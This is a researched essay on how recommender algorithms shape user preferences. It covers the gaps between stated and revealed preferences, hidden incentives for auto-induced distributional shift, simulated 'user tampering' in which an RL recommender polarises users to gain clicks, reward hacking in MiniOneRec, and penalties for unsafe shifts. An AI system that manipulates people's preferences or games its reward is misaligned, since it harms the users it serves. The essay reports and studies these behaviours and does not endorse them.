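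The gap is modest, though. The preprint, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), gives the averages on a scale where "no" counts as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Political tweets scored 0.52 in the chronological feed and 0.47 in the engagement feed, so people leaned towards wanting even the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Hostile tweets made up only 8.5% of the chronological feed and 11.6% of the engagement feed. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The audit is evidence that engagement ranking serves people worse on politics than a chronological feed does, but it doesn't show that the algorithm mostly served them things they didn't want.

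The two feeds also shared about a quarter of their tweets. The later experiment on X found that people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so the algorithm also influences the chronological feed. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Ranking by what people say

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person said they most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

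But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came mostly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those produced by the engagement feed. Ranking posts this way might make users' feeds more pleasant and more one-sided.

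This drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets tied because people could only answer yes, no or indifferent. The researchers had broken ties at random. When they favoured the less hostile tweets instead, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. They also point out that they had only 20 tweets to choose from, and that the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. With millions to choose from, a platform might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to see.

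*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the feeds of 715 American X users with how much they said, in autumn 2024, that they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model judged which values each post expressed. The accounts people followed tended to express the values they held (average correlation 0.30). But when the algorithm chose which of those accounts' posts to promote, it slightly favoured values that people cared less about (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

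Replies may explain part of this. People's likes and reposts mostly fitted their values, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and X has counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post could therefore receive more posts like it, argue with those too, and train the recommender to show them posts they dislike. Epstein and colleagues say nobody has yet tested this explanation causally, and their evidence on engagement comes from only 961 actions by 149 people.

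### When the unwanted becomes wanted

None of this requires the user's preferences to shift. The user in the table of moreishness has the same wishes in every row, and only the content changes. Milli and colleagues surveyed people's responses to two feeds at one point in time, so their audit cannot show whether either feed had changed anyone's preferences. A recommender can keep someone from what they want for years without changing what they want, and in that case switching to a better service would solve the problem at once.

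The two problems combine if people come to want what they once put up with. Kleinberg and colleagues treat users as unchanging and note that their model leaves out habit, but it is easy to extend. Suppose the appetite of the user who sees five items per visit and wants only two of them (*p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.5) grows over a year, so that *q* rises to 0.8. She now sees eight items per visit and wants five of them. By her new wishes, a visit is worth 7, which is 10 for the five items she wants minus 3 for the rest. By her old wishes, the same visit is worth −2, because she would have wanted only two of the items, worth 4, and the other six would subtract 6.

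If the company surveyed her before and after, her satisfaction would have risen from 1 to 7, and the share of items she didn't want would have fallen from three in five to three in eight. The company would probably conclude that its recommendations had improved, but they might be exactly the same. They would match her wishes better because her wishes had changed.

Whether this is bad for her depends on what she thinks of the new appetite. Ashton and Franklin argue that studying cause and effect can't separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, because a recommender may cause both. They sort likes and dislikes into four kinds by how people feel about having them. Besides the guilty pleasure, these are the righteous pleasure, which people are glad to have; the righteous hatred, which they are glad to feel; and the guilty hatred, which they wish they didn't feel. A recommender could turn a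 righteous hatred into a guilty pleasure if someone who despises celebrity gossip, and is glad to, comes to enjoy it after months of exposure and is ashamed of that.

If repetition formed a habit, it would raise *p* instead of *q*. The user would stay longer without wanting any more than before, and would get less out of each visit. Engagement would rise whether repetition raised *p* or *q*.

How often exposure makes unwanted things wanted is unknown, since the evidence on repeated exposure is mixed even for songs.

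### Do people know what they want?

All of this relies on what people say, and they may say what they think they ought to. Netflix came to distrust its users' star ratings for this reason. According to Marie Claire's *The Way You Rate Movies on Netflix Is About to Change*, many users gave serious films five stars but watched silly three-star ones far more often. Todd Yellin, then a Netflix vice-president, said that stars reflected "what you think you want to tell the world". In Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017), he says someone might give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. Netflix replaced the stars with thumbs up and thumbs down.

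What people say about their musical tastes can also differ from what they play. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford contrasts his own "pretentious blathering" about the music he likes with the record of what he plays. He thinks the view that behaviour reveals what people really want is only partly true.

The Netflix example is weaker than it looks, because people can rate films by one standard and choose them by another. Someone may sincerely think the documentary is the better film and still want a comedy after work. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people directly whether they wanted to see such tweets. Participants may still have been embarrassed to admit a taste for political fights, but this probably wasn't the main influence on their answers, because they turned down attacks on their opponents less readily than attacks on their own side.

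People can also misjudge their own preferences without being embarrassed about them. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that people overestimated how much an email's urgency made them want help with it and underestimated how much the effort of writing it did. The paper suggests that urgency sounds like a more professional reason to ask for help than avoiding thinking, but also that people may not notice the effort because hard emails feel routine.

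Often people haven't yet worked out what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. Half then answered questions from a language model about details they might have missed, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a feed of light humour. The other half wrote a second description without an interviewer. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one built from their first description, and 29% preferred the first. Those who wrote a second description were about evenly split between their two feeds. Someone's answer to a single question may therefore miss much of what they would say after some thought.

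Asking people about somebody else might reduce the embarrassment. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had 20 young Americans put together a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants judged their feeds to be better and more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. But people may be even more high-minded about what a stranger should read than about what they read themselves, and the study included only people who had earlier said they wanted high-quality news but had engaged with low-quality posts.

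Ranking by survey answers is difficult in practice because platforms survey people about only a small fraction of what they see and have to predict the rest. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. A ranking based on such predictions would often be wrong about what people would have said.

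Stated preferences are still useful. Cunningham and colleagues report that when platforms add survey answers to their rankings, people can become more likely to keep using the service. If the answers were mostly posturing, people probably wouldn't come back more often to a feed based on them. Engagement tends to overstate the appeal of things people can't resist, while surveys tend to overstate the appeal of things they admire, so a post that people both watch to the end and say they want more of is probably one they want.

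People can sincerely want things that are bad for them. Stray and colleagues give the example of someone with an eating disorder who asks for videos about dieting. If research shows that such videos make people with the disorder worse, a service that can infer the disorder has to decide whether to refuse the request, and it could not learn what to do from the person's clicks or survey answers.

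## Can a recommender learn to change users because it pays?

The myopic recommender in the pop and jazz example changed the listener's taste as a side effect. A long-horizon recommender also counts future engagement, so changing what people like can increase its total reward.

Suppose a listener likes any given folk song with probability 0.6, whatever she has heard before. She likes ambient music with probability 0.4 at first, but each ambient track she hears raises this by 0.05 until it reaches 0.9. A myopic recommender plays her only folk. One that plays only ambient music gets fewer likes on average for each of the first four tracks, but its average total equals that of the folk recommender after nine tracks and is higher from then on.

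What a long-horizon recommender plays depends on how much the future counts. Engineers usually set this with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. If *r*ₜ is the reward *t* songs from now, the recommender maximises

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

If each like is worth 1, the expected totals for this listener are:

| Discount factor | Always folk | Always ambient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (myopic) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
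| 0.75 | 2.40 | 2.17 |
| 0.95 | 12.00 | 15.62 |

With a factor of 0.75, a like ten songs from now counts 6% as much as a like now, and playing folk gives the higher total. With 0.95 it counts 60% as much, so the recommender does better by getting her used to ambient music. She may be glad of the change, since she ends up liking nine songs in ten. But the totals would be the same even if she had told the service she wanted to hear less ambient music.

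### People who are easier to predict

A recommender can also gain from changing people even when its only goal is to predict them accurately. Suppose half of a news site's readers click on 90% of political stories and the other half click on 50%. The best possible predictions are right 70% of the time. If the unpredictable readers leave, or start clicking as the others do, accuracy rises to 90%, although the recommender has become no better at predicting.

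*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases in which an algorithm's outputs change the data it receives. The audience may change, as when inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates. People's interests may also change. For example, people are more likely to think a false story is accurate if they have seen it before, and may then click on more stories like it. Only a change in interests is a preference shift, but either change can raise the algorithm's accuracy score.

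Krueger and colleagues don't think all such shifts are bad. For example, people want a crash-warning system to make drivers brake, even though braking makes its predictions false. A shift is a problem when engineers wanted a system to get better at predicting people, but it made people more predictable instead, which can also raise its accuracy score.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a learner's score. They call it *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

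In the folk and ambient example, any recommender that plays the listener enough songs has an incentive to change her. Myopic training doesn't expose the recommender to this incentive, because it never credits an ambient track with the likes that come later. A long-horizon recommender might still not act on the incentive, for instance if it never played more than two ambient tracks in a row during training.

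Companies that use myopic recommenders are therefore relying on a hidden incentive, perhaps without knowing it. The researchers mainly worry that an engineer could reveal it by changing the training method but not the metric.

They tested population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner side by side. At regular intervals it compares their scores, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as how fast each copy learns. The outer loop that selects which copies to keep can be non-myopic even when every copy is entirely myopic.

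### Two small tests

To find out when an outer loop reveals an incentive, Krueger and colleagues built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive it can detect. In one of them, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers:

*y*₁ ~ N(0, *s*σ²)  and  *y*₂ ~ N(0, 1)

N(0, *v*) is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance *v*, and *s* is a switch that is either 1 or 0. The learner's loss is the squared error of its guesses, so at any single step the best guess is 0 for both numbers. But the guess for *y*₂ also sets the switch for the next step. If that guess is above 0.5, *s* is 0 at the next step, which makes *y*₁ exactly 0 and therefore easy to guess.

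Guessing just over 0.5 for *y*₂ adds 0.25 to the expected loss now and reduces it by σ² at the next step. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 has an expected loss of 2 per step, while one that always guesses just over 0.5 has a loss of about 1.25. The second learner does better because its deliberately bad guesses make the task easier.

Learners that used ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses to reduce the current error, almost never did this. With population-based training they often did, especially when the population was large and the comparisons were frequent. This is probably because some copies go above 0.5 by chance. If they do so just before a comparison, their loss is low during the comparison, and the outer loop duplicates them.

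In the other test, the learner chooses at each step to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more now and costs a full point at the next step, so constant defection averages −0.5 and constant cooperation averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, which should have made every learner defect. Ordinary learners nearly always defected, but those with an outer loop often cooperated. (In a recommender, cooperating would correspond to giving up a click today to get more clicks from the same user later.)

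Some learners cooperated even without an outer loop. They used Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. When a learner mostly cooperates, cooperation usually earns it 0, because it usually cooperated the time before as well, and when it mostly defects, defection usually earns it −0.5. These averages can hide that defecting would have earned more, whichever action the learner had taken the time before. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the researchers had started it off with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, so it may be rare. Still, it shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

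### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and types with more loyalty to the site arrive more often. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts what the reader will click on and puts an article at the top of the page. The reader clicks on something, and the simulation then updates that type of reader:

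loyalty → loyalty + 0.03 × (interest in the top article)

interest in the top article → interest + 0.003

It also rescales each type's interests to keep their overall size the same. So liking the top article makes readers come back more, and seeing a kind of article always makes them more interested in it.

Twenty learners each ran their own copy of the site. In one version they learned separately, and in the other, population-based training compared their accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worst four with copies of the best four. Both versions used the same metric, but with population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the audience changed faster, and its interests changed both faster and more in total. Usually a single type of reader had come to dominate the site's audience within a few hundred steps.

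The recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, and accurate recommenders can speed up drift as a side effect, so faster drift alone wouldn't show that the outer loop had revealed an incentive. The researchers therefore also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Those with the outer loop had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60%, which is better evidence of an incentive than faster drift, but less when it was below 60%. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

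The simulation can't tell anyone whether news sites change their readers, because the researchers programmed the readers to change. They say so themselves. The result also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of readers and letting the audience change faster than people's interests. What it does show is that an outer loop can enlarge a shift that would have happened anyway, with no change to the metric. (A remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving learners between groups of users, worked in the two small tests but not here.)

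A company's experiments can also act as an outer loop, since the company keeps whichever model wins. The selection pressure is much weaker than in the simulation, which picked winners every ten steps. A seven-day test such as Yandex's could also reward only changes in users that improve its results within a week.

### User tampering

Krueger and colleagues' news recommender learned by supervised prediction, and only the outer loop optimised for longer-term results. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studied recommenders that directly optimise for future rewards.

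The analysis begins with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. In the simplest version, a recommendation *A* changes the recorded state *S*, which is the user's recent history of clicks, and the state determines the reward *R*. This version leaves out the user's interests. In a hypothetical example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

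Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore added a variable θ for the opinions and interests that the record doesn't capture. Recommendations can change θ, and θ affects later clicks. The diagram now has two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

*A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₁

*A*₁ → θ₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₂

The recommender gets a reward on the upper path because the user clicked on what it showed them, and on the lower path because it changed the user, who then clicked on something else.

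They call the lower path user tampering and define it in two stages. It is *learnable* if the recommender can increase its expected reward by affecting θ. A recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make through the same training if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

The comparison with a world of fixed tastes makes the idea precise, but it covers too much. A myopic recommender could also meet the definition. If hearing pop makes people like pop, a history full of pop predicts more liking for it than the same history would if tastes were fixed, so the recommender may choose differently. The definition also covers a recommender that introduces someone to opera because they will come to love it. The comparison can identify an influence on the recommender's choices, but it can't show whether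 that influence came from planning or was unwelcome.

### Five users and thirty articles

To see whether a recommender would actually learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated one that shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns one point per click. There were five users, who began with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
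| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simulation also had a rule for polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles went up by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75. The reverse held for right-wing users, and the centrist user's click probabilities stayed the same.

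If the factor averaged 1.1, for example, showing the strong left user one right-wing article would initially lose 0.3 expected clicks but add 0.04 to the probability of a click on every later left-wing article. So total expected clicks would rise if at least eight articles were still to come. Showing seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for 30 left-wing articles.

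Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender with a discount factor of 0.999, so the last article counted almost as much as the first. Its only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the users' politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked. For the rest of the session it showed them mostly left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist mostly what they already liked.

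The recommender learned much the same strategy each time the researchers retrained it. It also used the strategy on four new users with different starting probabilities, so it had not simply memorised the original five. Its reward counted only clicks, and nobody had programmed it to polarise users.

### How much the simulation shows

The result was close to inevitable once the researchers had chosen the rules. They used plain Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas deep Q-learning, which they say industry favours, might miss it. Because the polarisation rule let the recommender get more reward by tampering with users, the algorithm was bound to find a policy that did so eventually. The simulation adds a worked example of how elaborate that policy can be, giving up some reward partway through to get more later.

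The rule itself is doubtful. Kasirzadeh and Evans took it from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Whether this happens in general is disputed, and some of the field experiments described earlier found otherwise. Adding news from outlets with varied politics to people's feeds slightly reduced polarisation, and Democrats on X who saw more conservative posts barely changed their opinions. These results make the rule a weak basis for predictions about real feeds, though they don't refute it, because neither experiment gave people a long run of hostile articles.

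Tampering also gained the recommender fewer extra clicks than one might expect. The researchers compared their recommender with a simple policy that picks sources at random for ten articles and then sticks with whichever got the most clicks per article. The simple policy got about as many clicks overall. They find this worrying because their recommender learned to tamper when a harmless policy would have done nearly as well. But the simple policy isn't quite harmless, since about three of its ten random articles would come from the opposing side and polarise the user a little. A policy that never showed partisans opposing articles would have been a better comparison.

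Even when tampering would increase its reward, a real recommender may never learn to do it. In this simulation, a user's record can take fewer than two million values, and the recommender has three options at each step. Real services have far more possible records and options, and their users change for many other reasons while the recommender is learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that a recommender will not necessarily learn a strategy just because it can, and that their experiment reveals little about how tampering would appear on a real platform.

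### Reinforcement learning on real services

In the years since both papers appeared, companies have added a good deal of reinforcement learning to their recommenders. Much of it plans no further ahead than the systems it replaced. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that handles about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. During training, it generates 512 candidate videos for a sampled user, and another model scores each one by how much the user would probably watch, like or comment on it. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring videos more likely. A video doesn't get a higher score for making the user more receptive to a later one, so this part of the training doesn't expose the model to the incentive to change users.

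The same is true of the method in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The recommender learns to choose the next item using rewards from a "teacher" model that stays frozen.

Such systems can still go wrong by exploiting their scoring model. *MiniOneRec* (2025) reports that when the reward came from another recommender's scores, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the recommendations fell. Its developers suspect reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways that have little to do with the real goal. This differs from user tampering because the system exploits the scoring model without changing the user.

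*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender at Pinterest, an image and video platform, that accounts for the effects of its recommendations through the end of the user's session. It was trained on simulated users, whose responses came from Pinterest's existing one-step model. In a test on 40 million real users, it increased the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81% and the number saved by 3.69%. Measures of diversity did not change, and the paper reports no measure of users' preferences.

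This system has little incentive to change users' lasting tastes, because the reward stops when the session ends and the discount factor is 0.75, the value at which folk still won in the example above. It might learn to influence a user's mood for the next few videos if the one-step model predicts that one video affects the response to another. A complicated strategy would also be hard to find, because the catalogue has about 100 million items and even two recommendations in a row allow 10,000 trillion combinations.

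The clearest long-horizon case is another Kuaishou system, which *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes as fully launched. Its main objective is to minimise the time between visits, summed over many visits with a discount factor of 0.95. It selects videos indirectly by setting eight weights for each request, one for each kind of predicted response, such as watching, liking, following or commenting. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores.

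Compared with an older way of tuning the weights, this system made people open the app 0.45% more often after about 100 days and raised next-day retention by 0.053%. The difference in app use grew over that period. Cai and colleagues take the growth as a sign that the training was working, but users slowly forming a habit could produce much the same pattern, and they didn't report any test that could distinguish the two explanations.

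Other Kuaishou engineers have optimised the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a particular creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that this raised watch time on the short-video feed by only 0.131%, but increased revenue on a live-streaming feed, where viewers can send paid gifts, by 38.64%. Viewers may have grown more attached to certain streamers, or the system may have found viewers who were already willing to pay, and we can't tell which from revenue alone.

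YouTube has also used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that successive improvements to one such system each changed watch time by less than 1%. With average effects this small, the systems probably did not greatly increase most people's appetite for videos. They could still have changed a few people a lot, or changed what people watch without changing their total watch time.

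### When engineers choose the change

Some companies pursue long-term goals without using an algorithm that plans ahead. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) say in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that reinforcement learning remains difficult to deploy at Pinterest. They searched past data for early signs that people would keep coming back, and trained ordinary ranking models to favour recommendations that lead to those signs. Pinterest now uses this approach in its home feed, search, related items and notifications.

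One of the rewards is explicitly meant to widen people's interests. The engineers represent each user's established interests as a set of vectors and count an item as new if its cosine similarity to each of them is below 0.6. When a user engages with a new item, that example counts double in training. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of content rose by 0.18%, and saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%. Wang and colleagues introduced the reward because they believe people stay longer when they find new uses for the site.

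Pinterest does encourage a change in its users because it expects to benefit, but engineers made that decision and wrote it down. The change is also the opposite of the one critics usually fear. Simulated recommenders gain by making people more predictable, whereas Pinterest expects to gain by broadening their interests. The test measured engagement, but not whether people had become more interested in the new topics.

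Spotify's work on building listening habits is similar. The method estimates a podcast's long-term success from early signs instead of waiting months for the outcome. *Impatient Bandits* reports that the company adopted the method for hundreds of millions of listeners after a two-month test. A show that gets someone listening for months scores well because of its effect on that person, but the method doesn't plan sequences in which one show prepares the listener for another.

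### Has a real recommender learned to tamper?

None of these accounts describes a deployed system that learned to change people as the simulated one did. But they don't rule it out, because they report watch time, saves, revenue and return visits, but not what people liked before and after.

Kuaishou's retention system seems to have the strongest incentive to change users, since it is rewarded whenever someone gets into the habit of opening the app. Its eight weights are a crude way to change anyone's opinions, and it could hardly use them to deliberately show a left-wing user right-wing articles. But it could learn that some people return sooner if it gives more weight to comments, and it might then show them more videos that start arguments. Over a year, those videos could change their mood or their views without anyone having planned it.

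The kind of tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated should leave a trace in a company's logs, because the recommender has to show people items it predicts they will reject. An engineer could look for users who get a run of such items before their clicks increase. But a run like that might have an innocent purpose, such as finding out what a new user likes.

A recommender that learns to change users may also leave no trace of it. If people grow to like whatever they see, the most profitable change is often towards something they already prefer. A long-horizon recommender would then play pop to the listener in the pop and jazz example, just as the myopic one did. The logs would be identical, so nobody could tell from them whether the recommender played pop to change her taste or changed it as a side effect.

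## How could unwanted shifts be predicted and prevented?

To prevent unwanted changes in taste, a company would have to estimate people's preferences, predict how a new recommender would change them, and decide which changes to avoid. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do this before a recommender goes live, though they tested it only on simulated users. Other researchers have tried to design recommenders that gain nothing by changing their users. Companies have also given users more control over what they see.

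### Forecasting a change in taste

The method needs a record of the slates a service has shown people and what they picked from each, and an assumption about how picks depend on preferences. For the assumption, the researchers use the choice formula given earlier. Suppose one in ten songs on a listener's slates is jazz and the rest are folk, but half the songs she picks are jazz. She is then nine times as likely to pick any given jazz song as any given folk song. If the slates become half jazz and her picks become 90% jazz, the ratio is still nine, so her taste hasn't changed. If the slates instead stay one-tenth jazz and her picks rise to 70% jazz, the ratio is 21, and the formula implies that she has grown fonder of jazz relative to folk.

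Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to make such estimates from people's histories. At each step, the network gives a probability for every set of preferences *u* that the user might have next. Combined with the choice formula and the next slate, these probabilities predict the next pick:

P(pick *x*) = Σ P(pick *x* from the slate, given *u*) × P(*u*, given the history)

The sum runs over all possible preferences. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the picks people made. Training doesn't require data on anyone's true preferences, which no company could supply.

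The researchers can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their real history, and the new recommender produces a slate. The program then draws the user's pick at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds the slate and the pick to the history, and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how the user's preferences would develop.

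This forecast starts with people whom the old recommender may already have changed. A second version of the method therefore uses one network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and another to simulate how those preferences would have developed if the new policy had been in place from the start. In principle, this could reveal some of the earlier influence that an experiment on existing users misses, but only as far back as the logs go. In the tests, these estimates were generally less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

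The choice formula is the weak point because nobody knows the right one for real people, and different preferences can sometimes produce the same picks. When the researchers deliberately gave the network a somewhat wrong formula, its estimates stayed close to those of a program given the exact rules for how the simulated users changed. Larger errors in the formula worsened both the estimates and the network's predictions of picks. A company could notice the worse predictions because it can observe picks.

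### Safe shifts

A forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few courses that a person's preferences could take without much cause for concern, instead of trying to define good changes. They call these "safe shifts" and flag anything far from them for a closer look.

The researchers define a safe shift in two ways. The first is that the person keeps their initial preferences, which the researchers call very crude, since people's tastes change anyway. The second is the "natural preference shift", which would ideally be how someone's tastes would develop if they could see everything on offer and choose freely. No such data exist, so the researchers instead use how tastes would develop under random recommendations.

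Let *x*ₜ be the item a user picks at step *t* under the new policy, *u*ₜ their preferences by then, and *b*ₜ the preferences they would have had on the safe course. The distance between the two courses is

*D* = Σₜ E[*u*ₜ·*x*ₜ − *b*ₜ·*x*ₜ]

where E stands for the average over possible outcomes. The formula compares how much people value what they pick with how much they would have valued the same items on the safe course. Suppose a listener picks ten ambient tracks that are each worth 0.8 to her. If each would have been worth 0.2 to her by her initial tastes, and 0.3 after random recommendations, the distances are 6 and 5.

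The formula misses some changes because it counts only the items people pick. If the listener has also lost her taste for folk, and the recommender no longer plays any, the loss adds nothing to the distance. The result can be negative if the items someone picks appeal to them less than they would have on the safe course. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could easily replace this one.

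To prevent large shifts, they train the recommender to maximise engagement minus a penalty for each of the two distances. If each distance has a weight of one third, the training objective simplifies to

⅓ (current preferences + initial preferences + preferences under random recommendations) · *x*ₜ

added up over all steps. The recommender therefore has to find items that would please the person the user has become, the person they were, and the person they would have been with random recommendations.

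### A test on simulated users

In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle, and users value an item more the closer it is to their preferred direction. All users start at around 130° and interact with the recommender for ten steps, gradually adopting preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80° and especially around 270°, so a recommender gets the most engagement from users who have moved to 270°.

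Under random recommendations, users stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender drove them to the other side of the circle, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. The table shows the total value of what users picked, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement (current preferences) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Combined |
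| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

A company that looked only at engagement would choose the long-horizon recommender without the penalty. But the items it led people to pick scored slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut engagement by 30%.

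The researchers call this loss of engagement slight, but few companies would agree, since they celebrate gains of 1%. The loss is only 8% relative to the ordinary myopic recommender, which is more encouraging because most services have used myopic systems. Adding the penalty to the myopic recommender even increased engagement, but that may be a quirk of this simulation, since Carroll and colleagues call the penalised myopic recommender's behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

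The penalised recommenders were trained on the combined score itself, so a high score shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off by any independent standard. Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change people. The simulation therefore can't show how often real recommenders do so.

The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would probably not want to use an untested recommender on its customers, so the researchers also trained long-horizon recommenders on the network's imitation of the users. On the original simulated users, the one with the penalty scored 15.52 and the one without it scored 3.36.

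The network would have ranked the two recommenders correctly. It predicted a score of 15.15 for the penalised one, which was nearly right, but 7.17 for the unpenalised one, more than twice the true figure, so it missed much of the harm that recommender did. This is probably because the unpenalised recommender led users into situations that were rare in the logs. A new kind of recommender could do the same on a real service.

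The simulated logs were also unusually well suited to the task. In half of them, the recommender spent 80% of the time showing the same random mix that defined the natural shift, so the network had plenty of data close to the baseline it had to predict. Real logs mostly come from recommenders designed to please people. Carroll and colleagues expect that real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and that the method might need far more data, with more variety, to capture this.

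### Which shifts are unwanted?

Even a perfect forecast would not settle which baseline to use. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem for AI systems in general. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how they score each of the system's actions, and the actions can change that state of mind. The researchers assume the designers know all of this perfectly, so any remaining difficulty must come from the changing preferences.

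One of their examples is Bob, who at first gives any exposure to conspiracy theories a score of −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the same material at +100. A recommender that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The first exposure brings the total to −100, the second returns it to zero, and the third raises it to +100.

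Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences, the same rule will keep him one, and will draw him back in if he starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A music service that used the same rule could keep recommending the music its adult listeners liked at fifteen.

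People's initial preferences can also be a poor guide to what suits them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him, however unhappy he became.

The random baseline allows people to change, but it is a poor stand-in for how they would change without a recommender. They would hear music from friends, films and the radio, not songs drawn at random from a huge catalogue. Ashton and Franklin think penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising but find this way of doing it lacking. The natural course may not be a good one either, and according to the 2024 paper, a system that treats it as the ideal gives up on helping people improve on it. Such a system would be a poor fit for teaching maths or for helping a listener who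 wants to learn to enjoy opera.

Judging a system by people's final preferences would be worse, because any change would then count as justified if the system got people to approve of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or can leave the system doing almost nothing.

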